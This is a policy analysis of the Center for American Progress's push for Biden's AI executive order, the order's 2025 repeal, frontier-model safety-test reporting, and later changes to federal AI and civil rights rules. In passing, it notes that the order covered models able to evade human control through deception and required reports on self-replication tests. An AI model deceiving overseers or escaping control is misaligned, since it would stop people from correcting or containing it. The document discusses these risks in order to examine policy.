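# The Center for American Progress and the Repeal of Biden's Executive Order on AI

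## What the Center for American Progress asked for in 2023 and what Biden's order delivered

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a progressive think tank in Washington. Shahi and Conner (2023), two of its technology policy staff, called it "independent, nonpartisan" in a submission to the White House, while Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* described it as "influential" and "progressive". In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CAP urged President Joe Biden to issue an executive order on artificial intelligence. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the Biden order), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and CAP condemned the repeal. How much CAP lost depends partly on how much of its own programme the order had adopted. The order's text shows a more mixed result than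 CAP's praise at the time suggested.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to the officials who work under him. According to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for members of Congress, an order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on powers that Congress has delegated to him. A later president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama removed it again in 2009.

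Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has these limits. Its definition of an agency excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could only "encourage" them to act. The final section rules out any right that a private person could enforce in court and makes the work subject to available funds. Only a few provisions reached private companies directly. The main one required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and it rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act.

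### The Blueprint and Alondra Nelson

CAP built its case on a document the White House already had. In October 2022, after a year of consultation, the president's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It contains five principles for automated systems, a category that covers chatbots but also, for instance, the software landlords use to screen tenants:

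- Safe and effective systems: people should have protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: nobody should face discrimination by an algorithm, and developers should design systems equitably.
- Data privacy: systems should have privacy protections built in, and people should have a say in how others use their data.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
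- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put problems right.

The Blueprint came with a disclaimer that it was not binding guidance, even for federal agencies. CAP wanted Biden to change that.

By then, Alondra Nelson was at CAP. She is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a former acting director of the White House science office, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Alondra Nelson* credits her with leading the team that wrote the Blueprint. She became a distinguished senior fellow at CAP after leaving the White House, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Joins CAP as Distinguished Senior Fellow*. So CAP was urging the White House to put into force a text that its own fellow had overseen there. Her work gave CAP expertise on what the Blueprint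 required, but it also gave her a personal stake when she later judged, on CAP's behalf, how well Biden had done.

### The requests of April to August 2023

Adam Conner, CAP's vice president for technology policy, wrote its main proposal, *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shortly after prominent technologists had called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. He thought commercial incentives made a pause unlikely, and that a pause would be of little use without a plan. He compared AI to social media, where, in his view, government had let companies regulate themselves and this had harmed workers, families and democracy.

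His plan began with a new White House council on AI, which would coordinate the agencies and draft legislation for Congress. Its three co-chairs would come from the president's domestic policy, economic and science offices. Agencies would have 90 days to give the council a plan for applying the Blueprint to their own AI, and would implement it by 2024.

Conner added a second standard, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary federal guidance from January 2023 on finding and reducing an AI system's risks from design through to use. The framework gives organisations a process to follow, whereas the Blueprint starts from what people are entitled to expect. Conner wanted every AI tool deployed by an agency or federal contractor to go through a NIST assessment, with a public summary. He cited a 1949 procurement law as the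 president's authority to require this of contractors.

Other requests concerned existing laws. Agencies would publish a list of their existing powers over AI and a plan for using them, and would check whether AI in the businesses they regulate was hindering enforcement. Conner's example was a nursing home whose use of AI to set staffing levels could violate safety or civil rights rules written without software in mind. He also wanted Biden to amend Executive Order 12866, which governs how agencies write regulations, to require an analysis of how each new rule applied to AI tools.

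Conner's other proposals were longer-term. He asked for a national plan for job losses and other economic effects, and for scrutiny of competition in the AI market, including the dependence of large language models on a few cloud providers. He wanted the National Security Council and the science office to review "potentially existential threats", including "runaway artificial general intelligence", and to work out what a president could legally do about a dangerous system. Two administrations had struggled to act against TikTok, a foreign-owned company, and he expected acting against a domestic AI developer to be harder still. He also wanted the Commerce Department to study ways to track the chips and computing clusters that train large models, possibly through licensing.

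Conner wrote that an executive order "will not solve all the challenges created by AI", and he expected that Congress would have to legislate. In their July submission, Shahi and Conner set out what that legislation should do, none of which Biden could do by executive order. It would write two of the Blueprint's principles (safe systems and protection from algorithmic discrimination) into statute, designate a regulator, require government review before the riskiest uses went ahead, and give the president legal authority to turn off a dangerous system.

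By then the White House had announced that an order was coming, and CAP tried to strengthen it. On 3 August 2023 the Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other organisations, including the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. CAP played a leading part in the letter, which went out on its letterhead, listed it first among the signatures, and named Conner as one of three contacts. The signers went beyond his April report. They wanted the Blueprint to bind recipients of federal grants as well as agencies and contractors, and agencies to stop using any system that fell short of it. They opposed exemptions for any part of government, including law enforcement and the national security community. They also warned against a likely compromise, writing that compliance with the NIST framework was "not a substitute" for a binding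 Blueprint. They said the same of guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind agencies, unless an order backed it.

### The order against the requests

The verdicts below come from setting Conner's April list beside the text of the Biden order. They are not CAP's own.

| Conner's request | What the Biden order contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
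| White House council on AI | Section 12 created one, with the deputy chief of staff for policy as chair and 28 named officials as members | Adopted |
| Agencies to apply the Blueprint to their own AI | Section 10.1: OMB to set minimum practices, some "derived from" the Blueprint, for uses that affect rights or safety; national security systems exempt | Partly adopted |
| NIST assessment of all agency and contractor AI tools, with public summaries | Section 10.1: the minimum practices also drew on the NIST framework; OMB to recommend how to apply them to AI that agencies buy; no general duty on contractors' own tools | Partly adopted |
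| Agencies to list and use their existing powers over AI | Sections 7.1 and 8: coordinated civil rights enforcement, encouragement for independent regulators; no list | Partly adopted |
| Agencies to check how AI in regulated businesses affects enforcement, and make rules where needed | Sections 4.3 and 8: work in particular sectors, such as critical infrastructure and health; no general duty | Partly adopted |
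| AI analysis in every new regulation | No provision | Not adopted |
| National plan for job losses | Section 6(a): one report on labour-market effects and one on support for displaced workers | Partly adopted |
| White House Competition Council to take on the AI market | Section 5.3: agencies to promote competition with the powers they had; no role for that council | Partly adopted |
| Review of potentially existential threats and the president's powers to respond | Sections 4.4 and 4.8: a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, and a national security memorandum; no review of powers to stop a dangerous system | Partly adopted |
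| Report on AI for the public good, drawing on public discussions | No equivalent | Not adopted |
| Blueprints for using commercial AI in public services | Section 10.1: wider staff access to generative AI and easier purchasing; no blueprints for services to citizens | Partly adopted |
| Ways to track the hardware and models behind advanced AI | Section 4.2: reports to the government on the largest models and computing clusters | Adopted |

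Biden's order adopted two of the twelve requests, partly adopted eight, and did not adopt the other two. A stricter reader could grade the hardware row one step lower, because Conner had floated licensing for individual chips, which the order did not include. But he had asked only for a study, and Biden went straight to requiring anyone who acquired a computing cluster above a set size (initially, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI) to disclose its location and total computing power.

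The second row mattered most to CAP. Biden cited the Blueprint twice in the order, once in a statement of principles and once as a source for OMB's minimum practices. Those practices carried over much of it: agencies were to assess and reduce discriminatory effects, give notice when they used AI, monitor systems after launch, and offer human review of adverse decisions. But they covered only uses that affected rights or safety, and the phrase "where appropriate" qualified the list. Biden left the Blueprint itself non-binding, although CAP and its co-signers had called the route he chose insufficient without a binding one. He also left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum, although they had asked for no exemptions. The minimum practices did not, however, include a general exemption for police.

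The gap on existential threats is narrower than it looks. The order's definition of the models subject to reporting includes those that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", and developers had to cover any tests for self-replication in their early reports. Officials would have learned of the danger Conner had in mind, but they would not have had the legal plan he wanted for acting on it.

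### Nelson's verdict and the turn to existing law

In a press release on the day of signing, the Center for American Progress welcomed the order, saying it contained "many of the principles" CAP had been calling for since April, and credited Biden with an approach that included the framework of the Blueprint. That was fair as far as principles go. In an accompanying statement, Nelson commended the administration for acting "within the full range of its authority". Her claim that the order "ensures that consumers know when AI systems are in use" through watermarking and similar methods was less well supported. Section 4.5 required the Commerce Department to report on labelling techniques and then write guidance about them, and OMB to issue guidance on labelling the government's own content, but it did not require private companies to watermark anything.

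Nelson was more cautious about what would come next. She said some important guardrails, including privacy protections, "will only be able to be put in place by Congress". She also said CAP would help the administration and lawmakers carry the commitments through, "making them durable", which an executive order could not do.

Congress did not act, and CAP looked for powers that agencies already had. In June 2024 it published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* with Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. The report lists more than 80 steps that agencies could take under existing statutes, from labour law to banking supervision. Several were old requests. *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI* (Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, 2024) again proposed an AI analysis in the regulatory review process, a complete inventory of agencies' powers, duties on contractors,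 and a National Security Council memo on AI emergencies. All four match gaps in the table, which is some evidence that CAP too regarded the order as unfinished.

An example from the labour chapter shows how the method worked. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires most employers to pay at least the minimum wage for all hours worked, and one and a half times the regular rate beyond 40 hours a week. Labor Department regulations nevertheless let employers round timesheets to the nearest quarter-hour, a concession to the trouble of adding up minutes by hand. Take an hourly worker with no unpaid breaks who clocks in at 8:53 and out at 5:07, five days a week. Rounding turns 8:53 into 9:00 and 5:07 into 5:00, so the timesheet shows exactly 40 hours when she has worked 41 hours and 10 minutes. The missing 70 minutes are all overtime, worth an hour and three-quarters of ordinary pay. Shaw, in *Department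 of Labor*, argued that digital timekeeping had removed the excuse, since the software already knows the exact times. He proposed that the department rewrite its regulations so that only employers who track time by hand may round. The statute would stay as it is. (Much of the software in question is hardly AI, which is typical of the report's broad reach.)

The proposal is modest and its legal reasoning is easy to follow, but it depends on the Labor Department being willing to act. The other items on the list also depend on willing agencies, since CAP and its partner offered them as options to consider. They had not analysed the litigation risk of each one, and they expected the Supreme Court to weaken or end *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which judges gave weight to an agency's reading of its own statute. The Court overturned it at the end of June 2024. There was also little evidence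 that agencies would act unprompted. In 2020 Trump's OMB had required them to identify their statutory powers over AI, and by CAP's account only the health department appears to have answered in detail.

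## The repeal of January 2025 and the end of safety-test reporting

Trump revoked the Biden order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025 and gave no reason specific to AI. He used Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and listed the AI order as item (ggg). In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

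Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal of American AI dominance. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memos on how the government uses and buys AI.

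Sources disagree about which order revoked the Biden order, partly because the White House has been inconsistent. In section 1 of the 23 January order, Trump wrote that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", without naming any. In section 5 he referred to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", treating the revocation as already done. In December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he attributed the revocation to the 23 January order. The OECD (2026) does the same in its policy database, but misdates that order to 20 January and adds that it revoked all actions taken under the Biden order. The best evidence is a White House letter to the Speaker of the House dated 17 March 2025, in which Trump reported that Executive Order 14148 had revoked the Biden order.

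Biden's instructions to his officials lapsed on 20 January, but the guidance and memos those officials had already produced stayed in place until someone withdrew them.

### Nelson's statement

CAP replied on the day of the repeal with a press statement, the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. Nelson's part runs to two paragraphs and does not go through the order's provisions. It contains six claims of different kinds:

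- Trump was "creating chaos" for the people who develop and deploy AI. This is a factual claim about effects.
- Developers would no longer have to be transparent about their safety tests. She put this as a question (had it been "too much to ask"?), but the point is factual.
- Federal agencies would no longer set and uphold standards for cybersecurity and other AI risks. This is also factual.
- Trump had "no thoughtful replacement". Whether a replacement existed is a question of fact, and whether it was thoughtful is a judgement.
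- The repeal was politically motivated and "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires". This is a charge of motive.
- The public would be unprotected from AI's harms and therefore unable to enjoy its benefits. This is a prediction.

The claim about safety tests is the most concrete, because it concerns a legal duty on private companies that ended that day.

### How safety-test reporting worked

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era. It gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. In section 4.2 of his order, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to start requiring reports within 90 days.

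The duty applied to any company that was developing, or showed an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register text defines this as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. A company can hardly know before training how dangerous a model will turn out to be, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce set its own criteria. The interim thresholds were:

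- for most models, more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A company above the model threshold had to tell the federal government what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what it had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on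 influencing real or virtual events, and on self-replication.

Section 4.2 called for the results of whatever red-teaming a company had conducted, but it did not oblige the company to run any particular test in that early period. It also did not let officials block a release.

A worked example shows how few models the duty reached. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (another name for a weight) and each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

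6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 per cent of the threshold, even though the model was one of the largest of its day. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. The duty therefore fell on a small group of frontier companies, although a company below the threshold still had to report if it planned to cross it.

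Commerce began with a mandatory survey. The 90 days ran out on 28 January 2024. The next day, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies were about to start submitting safety test reports. By September the department had initial answers from major developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

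Commerce then tried to turn the survey into a standing regulation. On 11 September 2024, its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of relevant activity planned for the next six months, and the bureau would have followed up with questions. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but raised the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The comment period closed on 11 October. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, so no regulation was in place to continue the reporting duty after the repeal.

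### The White House's case and the other objections

The White House has argued in general terms that the Biden order was a burden. In his campaign platform, Trump accused it of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump, had warned that America would "hamstring" itself with onerous regulation while China raced ahead.

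These complaints do not identify a provision that took a known amount of a company's time or money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* quotes Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale and an admirer of the new administration. He thought the order was too long but strongly agreed with parts of it, and he declined to say what in it was harmful.

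A better argument against reporting concerned what it might lead to. The law firm Dorsey (2024) pointed out that Commerce's proposed rule restricted nothing by itself, but that the information could lead to further regulation of AI work across borders. A company that feared such regulation had a reason to resist reporting. But the existing duty asked a few very large companies mainly for information they already held, so the White House's case is a fairly weak answer to Nelson's question about whether this was "too much to ask."

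Others, who did not object to Biden's aims, doubted that the repeal itself changed much. Alexandra Reeve Givens runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had signed CAP's letter of August 2023. She told the Inquirer that the order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded", since agencies had written their reports and anyone could build on them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* likewise judged that repeal by itself "had little substantive impact", and that more would depend on how the review affected actions agencies had already taken.

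This weakens Nelson's claim about standards but does not refute it. NIST's published guidance survived the repeal on 20 January, but Biden's order had also created continuing duties. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors at least once a year, and the White House was to coordinate steps towards making parts of the resulting safety guidelines mandatory. The repeal removed the instruction behind both. Safety-test reporting was also a continuing duty, and according to the Inquirer it was still in force until the day of the repeal, so the "already completed" argument fails for that provision.

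Nothing had replaced the Biden order when Nelson spoke, but on 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan covered innovation, infrastructure and international policy, and it recommended that the government work with developers to evaluate frontier models (the most capable ones) for national security risks. It replaced much of the Biden order, though with different priorities, but it did not restore the duty to report, which was the protection Nelson named first. CAP's criticism therefore still holds for reporting, although it is out of date as a description of federal policy in general.

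Her other claims have less support. There is little sign of chaos among developers, who had one fewer legal duty, and Wang was looking forward to "deep collaboration" with the government. The Council on Foreign Relations did see a risk that the executive branch would face prolonged uncertainty if Trump scrapped all of Biden's main AI policies and started over.

The repeal was political in that Trump had promised it in his campaign. "Payback" is a stronger charge, and Nelson offered no evidence for it. The end of reporting benefited the largest AI companies, because they were the ones that had to report. This is as consistent with a sincere belief in deregulation as it is with her account.

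Nelson's statement that the repeal would leave the public "unprotected" goes too far. Companies reported to the government in confidence, and outsiders know little about how the exchanges worked, so nobody can show from public evidence that a report ever prevented harm. Existing consumer and civil rights statutes also remained in force. Nelson explained her reasoning about benefits more clearly to the Inquirer, where she cited surveys in which Americans were among the most mistrustful of AI in the developed world and argued that people won't adopt it until their concerns are addressed. That is plausible, but the mistrust she cited had built up while the Biden order was in force, so reporting to the government had evidently not removed it.

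### Voluntary testing, 2025 to 2026

The repeal left one safety body in place, the AI Safety Institute, which was set up in the Commerce Department under Biden and tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. Trump did not mention it in either January order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept its role in testing.

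Trump made a larger change on 2 June 2026, in the order where he boasted of slashing constraints. He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that nothing in the section on this framework authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called this a major shift from a more hands-off approach. She also described Biden's approach as voluntary, which fits the pledges he obtained from companies in 2023 but not section 4.2 of his order, under which Commerce "shall require"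 reports.

In September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord under which each company would adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the results. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised it. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord appears to have no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

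| | Biden's reporting duty | Framework of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Legal requirement | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Which models | Above 10^26 training operations, at first | Above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Those of the companies that signed |
| What the developer provides | Plans, security measures and its own test results | Access to the model itself | Internal and external audit reports |
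| Who receives it | The federal government | The federal government | A committee of the company's own board |

The June framework goes further than Biden's order by letting officials examine models themselves. They may learn more this way than by reading a company's account of its own tests. But the framework concentrates on hacking, whereas the reports Biden required also covered biological weapons and self-replication. It is also voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. Nelson's complaint about transparency is now mainly that disclosure is optional.

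The value of voluntary testing also depends on who does it, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has had an unsettled year. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November an Associated Press report carried in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said the White House arrangement had raised concerns about the centre's independence, since its officials had recently been asked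 to report informally to a White House office.

Members of Congress have proposed making disclosure mandatory again. A House bill from June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A broader draft from the same month would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and no new federal reporting requirement had replaced the one Trump ended.

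## What happened to the civil rights and worker protections

CAP has said little about which civil rights and worker protections ended when Biden's order was repealed. In her statement on the day of the repeal, Nelson mentioned people's safety and rights only in general terms, but later in 2025 The Guardian reported a warning from labour experts that the rollback left workers "at real risk".

How much was lost depends on what the protections had required. Most of what Biden offered workers, tenants and people claiming benefits was guidance on existing laws. The main exception was a set of binding rules for the government's own use of AI, much of which survives in a weaker form. Some of the most serious losses came from other Trump orders that were not about AI.

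### Rules for federal agencies

Biden had told OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB did so in March 2024 in a binding memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make their systems comply or stop using them. They could ask for an extension of up to a year, and their chief AI officers could waive individual practices. Intelligence agencies were exempt.

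The memo did not lapse with the Biden order, partly because Congress had also called for such guidance in statutes of 2020 and 2022. But Trump told OMB to revise it. In March 2025 the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, and twelve other organisations asked OMB director Russell Vought to keep the safeguards. They pointed out that Congress had told OMB to address discriminatory effects, and that Trump himself had started the public inventories of federal AI in 2020. CAP did not sign the request.

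The Center for American Progress got much of what it wanted. On 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced the 2024 memo but kept its basic design. It merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI".

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before use; agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Before use; a named official signs to accept the risk |
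| Testing before use | Required | Required, except for small, temporary pilots |
| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups; reduce harmful bias as well as unlawful discrimination | Monitor, where feasible, for effects that may violate civil rights law |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
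| Opting out in favour of a human | Where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, except in pilots where possible |
| AI that does not comply | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two texts closely and found the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler helped to write the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memo, so she has some interest in finding that the work lasted, but the wording supports their conclusion. The Blueprint covered systems that affect "equitable access to education, housing, credit, employment, and other programs". Vought's definition of high-impact AI has nearly the same list, but adds insurance and drops the word "equitable". Language that Nelson's team wrote for the nonbinding Blueprint is therefore still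 in force under Trump, in a form that binds agencies.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also describes continuity in the structure. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and Vought made the post permanent policy. An outside expert told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that the core requirements survived on paper, but that it "remains to be seen how faithfully" agencies would apply them.

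The change in deadline is underrated. The 2024 practices had been compulsory for only four months when Vought replaced them and gave agencies another year to document that they had put the new ones in place.

The reason for the cuts to discrimination protections is less clear. Vought's memo is about a third shorter than its predecessor, and Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some deletions may have been purely editorial. But they think the protections were probably weakened deliberately, because the new memo omits the words "equity" and "bias" and no longer requires agencies to address harmful bias that isn't illegal.

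### A benefits decision before and after

Both memos cover AI that is a principal basis for decisions about government benefits. For example, they would cover a model that scores applications for a disability benefit if a federal agency turned people down mainly because of their scores.

Suppose also that the model wrongly rejects 2% of eligible white applicants and 5% of eligible black applicants. The 2024 memo required the agency to test for significant differences like this. It had to reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made the government's service less equitable. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions.

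The 2025 memo does not explicitly require an agency to compare error rates. It requires the agency to consider civil rights in its impact assessment and, where feasible, to monitor the model for possible violations. A conscientious official would still compare the error rates, but one who didn't could plausibly claim to have complied.

The applicant's own position has changed too. In 2024 the agency had to tell her that its use of AI had led to the refusal, give her a way to contact it, and explain any right of appeal. Where practicable, it also had to let her choose a human decision-maker instead. (If the software had only been looking for fraud, she would not have had that choice even then.)

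Under the 2025 memo, an applicant refused by an agency after an AI model scored her file should still get a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Other laws still entitle her to notice of the refusal, but the memo does not require that notice to mention the model. She could appeal without knowing that a model was involved, which makes it harder to argue that the model got it wrong. The agency must still list its AI systems in a public inventory, but she would have to think to check it.

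She could not have enforced these rules in court under either president: like Biden in his order, Vought created no rights for the public.

Neither OMB memo would have covered a decision on someone's application for food assistance or Medicaid, because states run those programmes day to day. This gap existed before Trump took office. OMB encouraged agencies to consider making the practices it set out a condition of federal funding, but did not require them to do so. CAP and its co-signers had asked Biden in August 2023 to bind recipients of federal grants.

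### Advice to employers, landlords and states

For AI outside the government's own systems, Biden mostly asked departments to write guidance. In section 6 of his order, as published in the Federal Register, he told the Labor Secretary to publish principles and best practices on AI at work, covering job losses, job quality and the data that employers collect about staff. The department did so in 2024. Other agencies had to consider encouraging employers to adopt the principles, but no employer had to follow them. The Guardian counts them among the guidelines that the Trump administration removed, but calls them "directives", which makes them sound stronger than they were.

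Biden's order also told the Labor Department to issue guidance making clear that employers who use AI to monitor workers must still pay them for all the hours they work, as the Fair Labor Standards Act requires. This duty comes from the statute, so it applies whether or not the guidance is still in force.

Biden gave the Labor Department a year to explain how federal contractors could avoid discrimination when using AI to hire. The department produced a guide listing promising practices, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*. The guide was only advice, but Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, already required contractors to avoid discrimination and take active steps towards equal opportunity.

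Trump revoked that order on 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's AI order. He did so in a separate order on "merit-based opportunity", which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes. That separate order, rather than the revocation CAP condemned, removed a legal obligation on contractors and a protection for workers. Contractors must still follow the ordinary employment discrimination statutes.

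Biden told the Department of Housing and Urban Development to issue guidance on tenant screening, in which landlords use software to judge applicants by their criminal, eviction and credit records. The guidance was to explain how using these records can lead to violations of the Fair Housing Act and other laws. He also wanted similar guidance on housing advertisements delivered by algorithms.

Biden asked the health department for a plan, and the agriculture department for guidance, on how states and localities use automated systems in public benefits programs. Both were to cover appeals to a human and checks on whether outcomes were fair. The departments published these documents in 2024. They could have helped the woman in the example only if she had applied to a state that chose to follow them. The repeal did not by itself withdraw them.

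The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the main federal laws against job discrimination, began its initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness in 2021, two years before the Biden order. It advised employers on hiring software and gave workers tips on software and disability discrimination. As an independent agency, it did not need Biden's order to publish this material, so the repeal could not have cancelled it. The commission nevertheless took AI guidance off its website in January 2025. Akselrod and Venzke, two ACLU lawyers, wrote at about that time that agencies were "scrubbing websites of AI guidelines, protections for jobseekers, and more".

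When a government withdraws advice on how an old statute applies to new software, large employers can pay lawyers to work it out. Smaller employers and most workers rely more on the regulator's explanation, which also gives a worker something to show an employer and suggests how the regulator would judge a complaint. The ideas remain available, however, in a database of the Biden measures that the Economic Policy Institute, which favours stronger worker protections, built with the policy group Workshop so that states and others can reuse them. The institute also writes that the administration has rolled back "many" worker protections, but it does not list which, so its statement is weak evidence about any particular document.

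### Enforcement

The anti-discrimination statutes stayed in force because an executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress. A president can still influence how hard agencies work to enforce these laws.

Biden had instructed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights laws against discrimination involving AI. He had also told agencies to use their civil rights offices to prevent discrimination by AI in federal benefits. Both instructions lapsed with the repeal on 20 January 2025, and the 2025 memo only partly replaces the second.

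A larger change in April 2025 concerned disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because it harms one group more than another without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. For example, a hiring model may have no data on applicants' race, yet still reject more black applicants because it relies on something correlated with race, such as a postcode. It would be very difficult to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which is why Friedler and Selbst consider disparate impact much more important for algorithms than the rules against intentional discrimination.

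In his April order, Trump told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability (Federal Register, 2025). He cited part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. According to *Executive Order Will Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* (2025), a notice from the low-income housing coalition NLIHC, he also told the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI of the act, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

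Someone who suspects that a hiring algorithm violates Title VII can still file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and then sue the employer. Suing will be harder without a government investigation, since the employer and its software supplier hold most of the evidence. Under Title VI, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact at all. If federal agencies stop enforcing the Title VI disparate-impact regulations, nobody else can enforce them. For a benefits applicant whom a state's algorithm has treated unfairly, losing that enforcement may be worse than losing anything in the Biden order.

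### The promise to put workers first

The administration says it is on workers' side. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "We will always center American workers in our AI policy" (quoted in Frazier 2025, *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda*). He promised that AI would make workers more productive and that they would get higher wages, better benefits and safer communities. In its action plan that July, the White House proposed to teach more people to use AI, study its effects on the labour market and test new ways of retraining workers.

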